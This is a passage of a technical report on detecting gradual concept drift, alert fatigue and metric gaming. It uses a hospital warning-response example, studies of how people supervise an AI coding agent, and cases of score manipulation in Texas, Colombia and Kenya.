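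Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors on 16 data sets, and those with gradual drift were mostly among the harder ones. Detectors had to raise an alarm within a fixed number of cases from the start of the drift, which is stricter on slow changes than Cerqueira and colleagues' rule. The benchmark counted repeated alarms for the same drift separately from successes and false alarms.

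| Study | Length of gradual drift | Correct alarm | Classifier | Detector settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerqueira and colleagues | 500–2,500 cases | During the transition or an equal period after it | Keeps learning | Tuned on other data |
| Omar and colleagues | 1,000 cases | First alarm, if it comes after the drift starts | Fixed until the alarm | Default |
| Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues | 500–20,000 cases | In or after the batch where the drift starts | Fixed | Best found |
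| Iovine and colleagues | Varies | Within a fixed number of cases from the start | Keeps learning | Default |

Settings explain some of the disagreement between Omar and colleagues and the KDD benchmark. Cerqueira and colleagues found that tuning helped more on abrupt drifts, which widened the gap between abrupt and gradual drift, and Omar and colleagues did no tuning. Drift width doesn't explain the disagreement, since Omar and colleagues' width of 1,000 cases falls within the benchmark's range. The scoring rules in both studies make gradual drift look easier than it is, because the KDD benchmark uses a longer window and the 2024 study uses a shorter stable period. The KDD benchmark still found gradual drift harder, which makes its finding more convincing.

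The kind of data probably matters too. When Cerqueira and colleagues also ran 12 detectors on three artificial generators, F1 was higher for gradual drift in 32 of 36 comparisons. Omar and colleagues used only artificial streams, two of them from the same families. No study changed one factor at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The June 2026 evaluation by Khan and Sadaoui can't resolve this because it scores detectors only by how well the classifier performs afterwards. With one of the two classifiers, all six window-based detectors averaged 0.55 on both abrupt and gradual drift.

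### When the classifier learns the drift

The KDD benchmark leaves out incremental drift and several other features of the hospital's problem. Shuffling removes seasons, busy periods and any other order in time, and the true outcome of every case is available immediately. The classifier also keeps training on the changed data, so its errors can fall again before a detector has collected enough evidence of the change.

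Minato, Popineau and colleagues measured this effect in *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), using an adaptive random forest, a self-updating group of decision trees that replaces trees that become inaccurate. After a drift, routine updates to the surviving trees removed 98.6% of the temporary rise in errors. The first tree replacement removed only 0.71%, but it lowered outside detectors' detection rate by 31 percentage points. When false alarms were limited, the detectors missed increases in the error rate of less than 12 points. CUSUM and Page–Hinkley are especially vulnerable because they detect a drift only if errors stay high for some time.

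Results in the KDD benchmark fit this explanation. With an adaptive random forest on the electricity data, CUSUM and Page–Hinkley both had an F1 of 0 for swapped classes. With another learning method, OzaBoost, they scored 0.60 and 0.78, and Page–Hinkley tied for second place. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the detectors rank in largely the same order across classifiers, but this doesn't hold for Page–Hinkley. They also conclude that Page–Hinkley and EWMA are ineffective whatever their settings, though this may depend on the classifier.

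Iovine and colleagues also found that DDM's performance on one gradual stream depended on the classifier. DDM averaged about 238,000 cases between false alarms with one classifier and 1,400 with another. On their combined measure of delay, misses and false alarms, it was the best of three detectors with the first classifier and the worst with the second. Omar and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between the classifier and either delay or energy use. However, their classifiers didn't learn during monitoring, and they tested for the link with a rank correlation, which is poorly suited to categories with no natural order.

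EWMA's low ranks in these benchmarks therefore don't contradict its good result in the hospital example, where the chart tracks clinicians' responses directly against a fixed 50%. That setup has no classifier that could learn the decline and hide it. The hospital would face that problem if it monitored the errors of a prediction program that retrains every week. It could avoid the problem by keeping an unchanged copy of the program for monitoring, though accuracy could still hide the decline in the way described earlier.

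### A test with incremental drift

In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) tested incremental drift after setting the methods they compared to the same false alarm rate, an average of one every 200 steps. Their simulated models use two to eight inputs to predict a number, and the drift affects only 1% of the possible inputs. It either arrives all at once at step 30 or builds up between steps 30 and 60. At each step, the monitor can obtain the true outcome of 20 cases. Their method, PASS, chooses some cases that are similar to those with large past errors and takes the rest from regions it has not checked recently. It then applies an EWMA chart to the errors.

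Over 100 runs of each setting, incremental drift always took longer to detect than abrupt drift of the same final size. PASS detected both kinds fastest, taking 38.6% less time on average than random sampling for abrupt drift. Small changes were still hard to detect. When PASS split its checks evenly, it took 124 to 147 steps to detect an abrupt change as large as the noise, not far below the 200 steps expected before an alarm when nothing has changed. A change three times as large took about 21 steps.

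Incremental drift takes longer to detect, but it has reached only 70% of its final size after 21 steps, so a later alarm can still come at a smaller change. The longer delays therefore don't mean that more harm occurs before the alarm. Pyeon and colleagues report the delay but not the size of the change at the alarm, so we can't tell from their results which kind of drift uses more of a tolerance before the alarm.

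If a hospital can review only 20 charts a week, choosing them this way could reveal that clinicians have stopped responding to one rare type of warning. But the chosen charts would include too many suspicious cases to be representative, so the hospital would still need a random sample to estimate the overall response rate.

### A test plan for the hospital

The hospital should divide its stable records into two parts, one for setting the threshold and one for testing. It can then make longer test histories by drawing blocks of about eight consecutive weeks at random. Drawing single weeks would break up month-long staff shortages, much as shuffling the KDD benchmark breaks up its sequences. If outcomes come from chart reviews, the test should delay them by as long as real reviews take. When Oda delayed outcomes by 1,000 and 2,000 cases, alarms for changes in response came later by exactly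 the same number of cases.

The hospital would add declines of 0.1, 0.2, 0.42 and 1 point a week to these histories, as well as a sudden drop to 42%. Each change should start at launch in some runs and after a stable year in others. Blocks of eight weeks don't preserve a yearly pattern, so the hospital also has to add seasonal variation.

Suppose the response rate rises and falls by 2 points on either side of its average over a year, on top of a decline of 0.42 points a week, with no other noise. The table shows how the usual CUSUM with a fixed 50% target (k = 0.5, h = 5) responds.

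| Season when the decline begins | Alarm | Fall at the alarm | Rate reaches 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seasonal variation | Week 13–14 | 5.6 points | Week 19 |
| Seasonal rise beginning | Week 18 | 5.9 points | Week 21–22 |
| Seasonal fall beginning | Week 10 | 6.1 points | Week 14 |

The date of the alarm varies by eight weeks, but the fall at the alarm varies by only half a point. A pass mark in weeks would reward or punish the monitor for the time of year when the decline happened to start. The pass mark should therefore limit the change at the alarm, and it should leave time to respond. If staff need r weeks to act and the rate falls by s points a week, the fall at the alarm can be at most

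$$8-rs$$

With two weeks to act, the limit is 7.2 points for the hospital's decline and 6 points for a decline of 1 point a week. The hospital might require the monitor to meet the limit in at least 90% of runs at every slope. The standard error of a pass rate near 90% is 1.3 percentage points with 500 runs per slope, compared with 4.2 with 50 runs.

The runs without drift need their own limit on false alarms, for instance one in ten years. Seasonal variation makes that limit harder to meet, since by a rough calculation it would increase this CUSUM's false alarms from one every 18 years to about one every two or three. The hospital could raise the threshold, which delays the detection of real drift, or use a target that varies with the season. It should estimate the seasonal pattern from earlier years and keep it fixed, because a pattern refitted every year would absorb part of the decline.

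The earlier calculations suggest how some detectors would do without the seasonal variation. A decline of 0.42 points a week reaches the limit of 7.2 points in week 17. The EWMA chart should raise its alarm by then in roughly 19 runs out of 20, and the weekly chart in about 12 out of 20. At 1 point a week, the CUSUM would raise its alarm only after a fall of about 7.7 points, well past the limit of 6. To pass at that speed, the hospital would need a more sensitive monitor, more data each week or a faster response.

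## Allowing for people who get used to a system

The test plan adds straight-line declines to the hospital's records, but people's responses may decline along other curves, depending on why they stop responding. Hospitals often use the term "alert fatigue" when staff ignore warnings after receiving too many, but it covers several causes, which call for different remedies.

### Four reasons for ignoring a warning

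Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, give the usual explanation. A person who has seen a warning keeps a mental model of it and unconsciously compares the next warning with that model. If the two match, the person pays less attention. The response partly recovers after a break from the warning, and it also recovers if the warning's appearance changes.

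A habit is an action that a familiar cue triggers with little thought. It depends on what people did before, not only on what they saw. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, measure the strength H of a physician's habit of dismissing an alert with the rule

$$H_{t+1}=H_t+\alpha\,(a_t-H_t)$$

where a is 1 if the physician dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is the speed of learning. This is an EWMA of one physician's dismissals. With α = 0.05, a physician who dismisses every alert reaches half the maximum strength after 14 alerts and 95% of it after about 60. A physician who acts on every alert stays at zero, so habit should drive people apart.

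People are overloaded when they have too many warnings, or too much complicated work, to deal with each warning properly. Their response should depend on the current load, falling when the load rises and recovering when it eases. Overload therefore does not explain a steady decline under a constant load.

People may also correctly judge that the warnings are seldom useful. Ancker and colleagues mention "probability matching", in which people respond about as often as responding is useful. The response rate would then fall while people learn how reliable the warnings are, and stay level until that reliability changes. In the running example, every warning concerns a real hazard, so clinicians who judged the warnings seldom useful would be wrong. In many other systems, most warnings are false, and a falling response rate does no harm if people ignore only the false ones.

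| Cause | What the response follows | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Recent repeats of the same warning | Recovery after a break or a new design | Vary or space out the warnings |
| Habit | Each person's own past dismissals | Growing differences between people | Disrupt the routine, preferably early |
| Overload | Current workload and number of warnings | Recovery as soon as the load falls | Send fewer warnings |
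| Judgement | How often warnings prove useful | Continued response to the useful ones | Make the warnings more accurate |

### Thirty-six weeks of trial alerts

The hospital's fall from 50% to 35% comes from Embi and Leonard (2012), *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*. They recorded how 178 physicians responded over 36 weeks to alerts about a clinical trial recruiting patients. The response rate fell by 2.7% "for each advancing time period" and was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

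Later accounts differ on the length of that period. Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as 2.7% per week. A trade report, Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, gives it as 2.7% every two weeks, starting from about 50%. In that report, the rate then levelled off and was 35% in week 36.

The reported range fits a decline of 2.7% every two weeks. Eighteen such declines take the response rate from 50% to about 31%, while 36 weekly declines would take it to about 19%, far below the range. The 2.7% must also be a share of the current rate, because losing 2.7 percentage points every two weeks would leave a response rate of only about 1%.

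If the hospital's rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks, it would reach 35% around week 26, leaving time for the stable stretch that Health Data Management mentions. It would drop below 42% in week 13, six weeks earlier than on the straight line, although both paths start at 50% and end at 35%.

Referrals to the trial fell by almost three quarters, from about 33% to 9%, while the response rate fell by less than a third. If both rates are shares of the alerts, physicians made about two referrals for every three responses at the start and about one for every four at the end. Fatigue may not be the only reason, since physicians could have been running out of suitable patients. Either way, the alerts were meant to produce referrals, so a hospital that monitors only clicks could underestimate its problem.

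The response rate also fell more among community physicians than among those at universities. The statistical evidence for this is weak (p = 0.049), but the difference is still a reason not to assume one hospital's curve will fit another.

### Attention over five days and behaviour over three weeks

A falling response rate alone can't show that people are paying less attention. Vance and colleagues measured attention directly, by scanning the brains and tracking the eyes of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 20 computer security warnings four times in the same form, and another 20 in four different forms, which added a symbol, a red background or one of two animations. The researchers also showed 20 new images of ordinary software each day, to separate habituation from tiredness.

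Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell with repetition. People also fixed their gaze on a warning fewer times, from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Both measures declined less for the warnings that varied.

In the eye-tracking results, fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repeat within a day, or about 0.76 from the first showing to the fourth. Overnight, people regained 0.37 on average, roughly half of the loss. The net loss of 0.39 a day adds up to about 1.6 fixations by the fifth day, close to the observed drop. The eye-tracking data suggest that recovery shrank over the week. The brain scans showed no significant trend in recovery, although they detected no recovery on the last day.

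Their second experiment measured behaviour in a more natural setting. For 15 weekdays, 102 students downloaded apps to their own phones from a store the researchers had built, and saw about five permission warnings a day. The instructions told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. The share of risky apps refused fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing. For the two groups together, it fell to 64%.

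The difference between the groups is good evidence of habituation, because a new colour or animation gives people no information about whether an app is risky. The decline in both groups may also have other causes. Students who installed a risky app came to no harm, so they could have learned that the warnings did not matter. The 102 participants do not include 32 recruits who dropped out within the first week and might have behaved differently.

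The evidence of recovery on the phones is weaker. In the statistical model, a break of a day or more offset the drop in adherence from about 29 warnings, or roughly six days' worth, but a 95% interval for the effect of a break just includes zero.

The curve also has a different shape from the one for the trial alerts. For warnings that never changed, the fitted model implies a fall of 13 points over the first 35 warnings and about 22 over the next 36. The data do not establish this shape, because the model assumes a constant effect on the log-odds, which always produces a slow start when compliance begins high. The shape is still plausible for systems that begin with nearly full compliance. Starting from the hospital's 50%, the same assumption gives almost a straight line.

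### Reminders that did not wear out

Ancker and colleagues found no such decline. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years, using records of almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. To test for desensitization, they tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

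The number of reminders and how often they repeated did predict acceptance. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The results fit overload from complicated work and uninformative reminders better than overload from work in general.

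This is a serious objection to treating every decline as habituation, but it rests on only six reminders. A reminder qualified if at least ten clinicians had received it five times each, and habituation may need more exposure than that. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been so used to reminders in general that a new one in the familiar format seemed hardly new. The overload figures come from comparing clinicians with one another, so they do not prove that one more reminder would cause a 30% drop.

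If it did, the hospital's rate would fall from 50% to 35% as soon as a software update added one warning per visit. The fall would be as large as in the 36-week study but abrupt, and removing the warning should reverse it.

Wang and colleagues analysed 66,049 alerts sent to 1,152 physicians in Singapore about patients who had had a urinary catheter for a long time. Physicians dismissed 91% of the alerts, and the average time they spent on one fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. Past dismissals were strongly associated with future ones, and the association held at every level of seniority.

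The statistical models compare each physician with themselves, which removes fixed differences between people. But the alert disappeared once a physician acted on it, whereas if they dismissed it, it returned every time they opened the record. A physician who had decided that a patient should keep the catheter could therefore produce many dismissals from one sound decision. Faster responses are ambiguous too, because people need less time to recognise a text they have read before. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that habit causes the dismissals. Response time is still worth recording in a monitor, since it can keep changing when the dismissal rate is already too high to rise much further.

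### Measuring fatigue against a baseline

Researchers have seldom said what counts as alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. The most common measures were the number of alerts and the shares that clinicians overrode or accepted. Only three reviews reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

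That omission matters because an override can be the right response. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81% of the physicians surveyed felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts, and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread. When the researchers removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly. Those alerts apparently had little effect, so ignoring them may have done little harm. The result does not show whether physicians then paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

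Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. Nobody has yet tested this proposal, but its fixed baseline makes it suitable for detecting a slow decline. A hospital with a safety argument should check whether the fall exceeds the largest one that argument allows, rather than whether it is statistically significant.

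The timing of the baseline needs care. If the response rate follows the trial-alert curve and the hospital uses the average of the first 12 weeks, the baseline will be about 46% instead of 50%. That error uses up about half of the 8-point tolerance. A baseline from the first week or two avoids most of this error but is noisier. It may also capture an unusual burst of interest in a new system, so some of the later fall would be a return to normal.

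### People who supervise coding agents

Software developers now face a similar flow of prompts from AI agents, programs that write and run code on their behalf. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise the company's agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

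Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from start to stop.) Although the first trend alone looks like a loss of care, Anthropic interprets the two together as a change of method, in which people stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

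That reading is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving each step. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate could therefore rise from 5% to 9% without people stopping any more dangerous actions.

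Whether the change matters depends on the safety argument. If the argument requires a person to approve every action, it fails in any session with full auto-approval, however closely the user watches. If it requires people to stop most dangerous actions, neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate can confirm that they do. For example, a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, but a careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the actions were acceptable. It also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they had not stopped reviewing its work altogether.

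The post also describes a more direct test, in which a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation or habit within a single session. However, each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Because the post argues for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, its human figures are worth replicating elsewhere.

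On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made that automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. This abrupt change in the product made an approval rate from February an outdated baseline for those users, whether or not their attention had also changed.

### People who stay and people who leave

The rise in auto-approval was found by comparing users at different levels of experience, and not everyone becomes experienced. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the results appeared five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

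An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose cautious users auto-approve 10% of their sessions and keen users 45%, and nobody changes. If 70% of new users are cautious, the rate among new users is 20.5%. If most cautious users leave or use the agent only occasionally, so that 90% of those who reach 750 sessions are keen, the rate among experienced users is 41.5%. This matches the reported rise, even though no individual became more trusting.

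Adjusting for the kind of work may not remove the problem. The trade site PPC Land reports another Anthropic analysis in which people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after controls for task, model, country and use case. They may have learned to use it better, or people who had little success may have given up before six months.

An analyst can separate these explanations by comparing the first 50 sessions of people who later left with the first 50 of those who stayed. If the two groups differed from the start, at least part of the trend comes from who remained. The hospital can do the same with each clinician's first few weeks. Departures can also hide a decline, for instance if the clinicians who respond least to the warnings move to another ward because the warnings irritate them.

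### How new arrivals hide a decline

New users can keep an average steady while every existing user changes. The typical turn in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and almost all of the distribution was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic says it would expect stability when many inexperienced people join, because they give the agent less freedom. The published figures are consistent with new users hiding a change among existing ones, but do not prove it, because they do not track individual users' turn lengths.

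The hospital's numbers show how masking works. Suppose each clinician's response rate falls by 0.42 points a week, from 50% on arrival to 35% after 36 weeks. Suppose also that clinicians stay for 36 weeks, that one thirty-sixth of the staff leaves each week, and that new clinicians start at 50%. After t weeks, a share t/36 of the original staff has been replaced by people who have used the system for t/2 weeks on average. Up to week 36, the overall rate is therefore

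$$50-0.42\,t\left(1-\frac{t}{72}\right)$$

The hospital's overall response rate levels off at 42.5% and has no drift from week 36 onwards, even though every clinician is becoming less responsive. Nearly half the clinicians are below 42% at any time, but the overall rate never falls below 42%.

If the safety argument concerns only the hospital's overall rate, it still holds by only half a point, and only while new staff keep arriving. If arrivals and departures stopped, the rate would drop below 42% within two weeks and reach 35% after another 34 weeks. The argument would fail sooner for any group of patients whose warnings go mainly to long-serving clinicians. A gradual launch has a similar effect. If a new ward joins every week, the overall rate falls only half as fast as the first ward's, then falls faster once every ward has joined.

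The hospital can uncover the decline by grouping warnings by how many the clinician had already received. With three equal groups, each has about 67 warnings a week and a standard error of about 6 points, so each group needs three weeks of data to roughly match the precision of one week for the whole hospital. The hospital can then combine the groups in fixed proportions, such as one third each, so that a change in the mix of new and experienced staff does not alter the result. To see the decline in individual clinicians, it has to compare the groups or follow the same clinicians over time.

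### Which curves to test

A monitor should be tested on at least the curves in the table. The table gives the alarm times on noise-free data for two of the detectors compared earlier, with the same settings. All three declines begin at launch, as habituation normally would.

| Overall response rate | Drops below 42% | CUSUM, fixed 50% target | Page–Hinkley, average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight fall to 35% in week 36 | Week 19 | Week 13–14 | Week 21–22 |
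| Falls 2.7% every two weeks, then stays at 35% | Week 13 | Week 10 | Week 18 |
| Straight fall in each clinician, with steady turnover | Never (settles at 42.5%) | Week 15 | Week 38 |

The fast early decline leaves less time to respond. The CUSUM raises its alarm only three weeks before the safety argument fails, compared with five or six when the decline is a straight line. Page–Hinkley is five weeks late, because its reference falls along with the data during the steepest part of the decline. With turnover, the CUSUM detects the change while most of the staff are still from the original group. The same CUSUM, installed a year later with the current 42.5% as its target, would have nothing to detect.

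The rise and later decline seen with the reminders suggests another test, because an average since launch still includes the early good weeks and a CUSUM does not. Tests should also include a sudden drop when the number of warnings increases, and a decline that partly reverses after each holiday. A rising rate after a holiday may look like the end of the problem when it is only a short recovery.

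For curves based on habituation, the hospital should lower each clinician's expected response according to the number of warnings that person has received, not the calendar week. The expected response then falls sooner for clinicians who receive many warnings and starts from the beginning for those who join later. The hospital can work out the overall curve from its own staffing records.

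## Allowing for people who learn to game a system

Gaming a rule means changing behaviour or records to get a better result from it without changing what it is meant to measure. Clinicians can get used to a warning without any such motive. Suppose the hospital begins to review every ward that acts on fewer than 42% of its warnings. Staff can avoid a review by correcting more hazards, or they can game the rule by clicking "dealt with" on warnings they have not read.

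### How gaming spreads

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, treat gaming as a trade-off. A person who would naturally do something x₀ times a week does it x times instead. The rule pays β for each time, and the effort of changing costs more the further the person moves:

$$\beta x-\tfrac{1}{2}c\,(x-x_0)^2$$

This is largest when the person shifts by β/c. Doubling the reward doubles the shift, and so does halving the cost.

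A rule with a cut-off works differently, because the reward B is all or nothing. A person who is d points from qualifying gains by gaming only if ½cd² is less than B, so gaming pays for anyone closer than

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{2B}{c}}$$

If the benefit is worth $90 and c is $20, that distance is 3 points. If advice from a friend halves the cost, the distance grows to 4.2 points. People further away have no reason to change.

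Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper of that name by Hardt and colleagues. The task is to design a rule for sorting people who know the rule and can spend effort or money changing their recorded features to get a better result.

How fast gaming spreads depends on how people learn the rule. A leaked formula can reach thousands of people in a month and cause nearly abrupt drift, while word of mouth is slower and causes gradual drift. People can also learn the rule from enforcement. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Chilean fish vendors, who learned from increased inspections how to get round a ban on selling an endangered fish.

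### Gaming that improves the monitored number

A monitor designed to detect a falling response rate will not raise an alarm when clinicians push the rate up with empty clicks, which respond to a warning without correcting the hazard. Empty clicks on 8% of warnings could also keep the recorded rate at 50% while clinicians corrected only 42% of hazards.

Test scores in Texas may have risen in this way. From 1994 the state tested pupils in reading and mathematics in most grades and used the results in evaluating teachers and principals. Pupils also had to pass to graduate. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test given to samples of pupils across the country. Texas schools had no reason to game the national test, because their results brought no rewards or penalties.

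Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test, they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour. The state scores rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations more over the four years, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation a year. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas made large gains on the national test, well above the country's average, but its gains on the state test were even larger.

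Klein and colleagues did not study what caused the difference, so the difference is not a direct measure of gaming. They mention heavy test preparation, documented cheating, and making weak pupils repeat a year, which can raise the average in each grade. The two tests may also cover different skills. In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, Haney found a similar divergence among older students. From 1994 to 1997, the share who passed all three state exit tests rose by 20%, while the share who passed all parts of a college readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. A change in who took the readiness test could explain part of that fall.

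Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes an apparent conflict between Klein and colleagues' study and another RAND study, which had reported favourably on Texas's national test results. Klein and colleagues point out that the other study compared Texas with other states after adjusting for students' backgrounds, and did not check whether gains on the state test also appeared on the national one.

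Nobody in Texas was running an alarm that could have caught the divergence. The national test covered only a few grades and did not take place every year, so it could not have served as a frequent check. An alarm for falling scores would not have gone off, and people would have taken one for rising scores as proof that the programme worked. The evidence came from comparing two measures of the same skill, only one of which schools had a reason to inflate. The hospital's comparison of clicks with randomly chosen charts works the same way.

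### A few people near a cut-off

An average can also miss gaming because few people do it and each of them changes very little. In an invented example, a benefit has 10,000 applicants a year. Their need scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and anyone who scores 50 or less qualifies. Each year another 2% of applicants, all of them within 3 points above the cut-off, lower their scores by 3 points.

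In the first year, 200 people each move down by 3 points, so the average falls by 0.02 × 3, or 0.06 points. The standard error of the average is 15/√10,000, or 0.15 points. The change is much too small to notice, but 2% of all applicants now receive the benefit wrongly.

A better statistic uses only the scores near the cut-off. Without gaming, about 793 people should score between 47 and 50, and about the same number between 50 and 53. Gaming moves people from the higher group to the lower.

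| Year | Applicants gaming | Average score | Share admitted | Share of the 47–53 group below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 49.94 | 52% | 63% |
| 2 | 400 | 49.88 | 54% | 75% |
| 3 | 600 | 49.82 | 56% | 88% |
| Standard error | | 0.15 | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |

After one year the average has moved by 0.4 standard errors, and the share below the cut-off has moved by 10. If the programme can tolerate wrong admissions of up to 5% of applicants, they exceed that limit in the third year, when the average is only 1.2 standard errors from its original value. By the fourth year almost everyone just above the cut-off is gaming, and the average stops moving at 1.6 standard errors. A yearly check with a threshold of three standard errors would have only about a 5% chance of raising an alarm in the first three years. From the fourth year on, chance variation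 would trigger an alarm in about 8% of years, so the chance of having had at least one alarm would not pass 50% until year 11. The CUSUM used for the hospital (k = 0.5, h = 5), with one observation a year and no noise, would raise an alarm in year 7.

The share admitted also moves clearly, by four standard errors in the first year, but it would move just as far if a mild recession lowered everyone's score by 0.75 points. A recession would hardly affect the comparison near the cut-off, because a smooth shift of the whole curve leaves the two groups almost equal in size. The office also knows without a validation period that the groups should be about equal, and years of gaming cannot gradually change that expectation.

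However, the comparison needs a known cut-off and plenty of cases near it, and it fails if people who game the system overshoot the cut-off. For example, someone who lowers a score from 52 to 31 leaves the group just above the cut-off but does not join the group just below it.

### Colombia's poverty score

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found a pile-up of this kind in records covering about 18 million people. From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households about their homes, education and income. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipal staff ran the interviews and processed the data.

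In the first years, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities conducted an unusually large number of interviews around elections. Sometime after July 1997, local officials received a presentation and a pamphlet explaining the formula. After that, the distribution of scores developed a sharp drop at exactly 47.

| Year | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
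|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated size of the drop | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.55 |

The estimates up to 1997 were statistically indistinguishable from zero. About half of the eventual rise came in the first year, and the rest took three more. In the published version of the paper, Camacho and Conover (2011) say the drop emerged suddenly, which fits a formula spreading among officials better than a trick spreading slowly among applicants. From 2001 the size of the drop barely changed, so a monitor that compared each year with the one before would have found no drift, although the gaming was close to its peak.

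Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the drop at 47. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 showed no such drop when scored with the same formula. The formula did not favour scores just below the cut-off, and municipalities had not moved on to poorer neighbourhoods over time. The drop was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer, but only in the six months before an election, which suggests that politicians were involved.

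Checking the arithmetic would have missed most of the manipulation. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so people must usually have changed the answers and not the final score. Repeated answers were more revealing. The researchers flagged about 415,000 people, some 2% of the total, in places and months where unusually many families had nearly identical answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off of 47, compared with about half of the respondents in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. Comparing the groups on either side of the cut-off would not have caught them, because their score was too far below it.

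By a rough estimate, officials changed the scores of three million people, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. This is much larger than the invented example, and the whole distribution of scores had visibly moved towards poverty by 2003, but an analyst who watched only the average could have concluded that the country was getting poorer. Camacho and Conover exposed the gaming afterwards from stored records. They describe safeguards but no continuous monitoring, so this was not a case of a detector failing to notice the change.

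### One week of gaming in Kenya

Field records rarely show how people would have behaved without the rule. Björkegren and colleagues observed this directly in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone users in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use, much as lending apps in Kenya do to assess borrowers. Participants had no incentive to change their behaviour in some weeks and were paid for one behaviour in others, for example 3 shillings for each text sent. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change.

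*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study, puts the cost c at 0.03 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. The formula β/c then implies that a reward of one cent per text or call would lead a typical person to send about 33 more texts a week, make two more calls and receive one more.

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to test different behaviour. The researchers knew the participants' real incomes from a survey, so they could measure how wrong the predictions were.

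In the 2020 results, disclosing the formula raised the average error of a standard prediction rule by 23% across three outcomes, from $4.00 to $4.93. A rule that accounted for how hard behaviour is to game had an average error of $4.31 when disclosed. It gave less weight than the standard rule to texts, which are easy to change, and almost as much weight to calls.

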